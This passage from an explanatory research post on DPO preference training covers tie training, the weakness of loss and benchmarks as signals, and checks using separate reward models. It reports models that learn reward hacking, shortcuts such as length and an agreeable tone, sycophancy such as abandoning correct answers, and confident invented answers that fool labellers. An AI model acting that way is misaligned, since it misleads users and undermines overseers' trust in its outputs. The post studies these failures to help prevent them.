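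In an October follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth training on. The policy learns nothing from a tie it already scores as equal, so they pick the ties where its two scores differ most. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. On real safety data in which they had planted emojis, mostly in the safe responses, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. They leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

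*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie with the reverse of the usual style preference, rather than at random, and gives these labels just enough weight to cancel the average difference in style. This removes the bias at the start of training but not the leakage through correlated features, so the method relies on short training.

One of the two main objections in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* was that changing the dataset to weaken a correlation seemed somewhat like cheating. The reply was that this is an especially easy change. A developer who knows a feature is spurious can build pairs in which the better response has less of it, but ties also work on features nobody has thought of, provided the tied responses happen to differ in them. Many annotators can already mark two responses as equally good, and the authors have the impression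 that some companies discard these pairs.

The other, more serious objection is that to find ties, someone has to judge whether two responses really are equally good, and they may be able to tell only which one looks better.

### What training statistics miss

Developers can't rely on training metrics to detect these problems. Earlier experiments showed that loss and preference accuracy are both weak indicators of the quality of what a policy writes, and recent work on Olmo-style recipes adds some examples.

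*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference pairs from one strong and one weak model with pairs built using a pool of models and a judge. Averaged over models and training settings, the two kinds of data produced very different margins and accuracies during training. The paper attributes the difference to extra signals in the first kind, which let the policy raise its margins and accuracies without performing correspondingly better.

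When Instella-MoE was trained with DPO, the training converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than it had before. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and its developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load between those subnetworks. The drop therefore wasn't necessarily caused by reward overfitting, but like reward overfitting, it didn't show in the loss. The developers noticed it because they compared the model with its version from before DPO.

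Benchmarks also have gaps. The Olmo 3 report describes steady gains through the training stages for the reasoning models, but gains of that kind would not have shown a developer that the chat model had become more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer. Blank and colleagues discovered this by testing for it. A developer therefore needs to test behaviour that the preference data don't cover, both before and after DPO, and these tests will catch only the changes that somebody thought to look for.

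### No second score

In an early online discussion of DPO, Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that DPO had turned reward hacking from an explicit problem into an implicit one rather than removing it. He said he wasn't confident, and suggested studying it the way Gao and colleagues had studied separate reward models. Rafailov and colleagues did much the same in 2024 and found a similar rise and fall in quality, which supports his guess.

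The problem is harder to inspect because DPO's reward is implicit. This reward can't be used to check the policy, since it is high exactly where the policy has raised a response's probability. In the medicines example, a separate reward model might give a low score to C, the invented answer. A low score for an answer the policy strongly favors would be a warning.

This limit is easier to work around than the others, because a developer can train a reward model on the same pairs and use it only as a check, which takes far less compute than reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3's recipe already includes a reward model to score the data. But this check is only partly independent of the policy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* notes that separate reward models also learn to reward length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, and the theorem on spurious features applies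 to them as well. If the policy and the reward model learned the same shortcut from the same pairs, the check would miss the resulting errors. A person, or a reward model trained on different comparisons, would be a better check.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

These results do not mean that DPO usually makes models worse. Olmo 3 improved, and so did Instella-MoE after its fix. The damage also depends heavily on settings that developers control. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the supervised Olmo 3 7B model with a variant of DPO that uses several responses to each prompt. It reports average scores on six mathematics benchmarks at two points in each run.

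| Supervised term | $\beta$ | Earlier checkpoint | Score | Score after 1,139 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 200 steps | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| Yes | 2 | 500 steps | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| Yes | 5 | 600 steps | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Yes | 10 | 600 steps | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| Yes | 15 | 1,100 steps | 51.1 | 49.6 |

The model ended up unable to solve anything without the supervised term, but with it the longer runs lost at most about four points, and less at a high $\beta$. The smaller differences may be noise, since the last row shows a change of 1.5 points in only 39 steps. The earlier checkpoints also differ from row to row, which suggests that someone picked them for their scores. Still, the large losses occur at the settings where one would expect them, and developers can avoid them by testing checkpoints.

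Much of the sycophancy problem lay in how the preference pairs were built, which developers can change. Tülu 3, an earlier open model, used DPO pairs in which the responses came from a pool of models and GPT judged them, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues regenerated those responses with one large and one small model, keeping the prompts and the loss the same, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

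All of these are failures of estimation, as in Gopalan's account of misspecification. DPO infers the wrong reward from preferences that may themselves be good. Ties, fresh comparisons, a different loss or a separate reward model can help by improving the estimate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that rewards generalise to new texts only under certain causal assumptions, and recommends collecting data through targeted interventions instead of only observing which responses people prefer.

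Flawed human judgement is a different problem, and a better estimator can make its effects worse. If C, the confident invention, fools the people who compare it with A, a method that learned their preferences perfectly would train the policy to give C more often. Sycophancy can arise from either problem. In Olmo 3 it spread from one model to another without any labeller rewarding it, but people may also prefer answers that agree with them.

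In practice the two problems overlap, as a commenter on tie training pointed out. For example, quick judgements of quality might have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and careful ones 0.95, with both tending to be wrong about the same responses. Training on labels from quick judgements teaches the policy to produce whatever looks good at a glance. Careful judges could pick out ties, and training on those would weaken this tendency. The person who replied to the comment accepted this description and agreed that tie training can't take a policy beyond the most careful judgement available. If a bad response fools even the careful judges, they will mark it as equal to or better than a good one.
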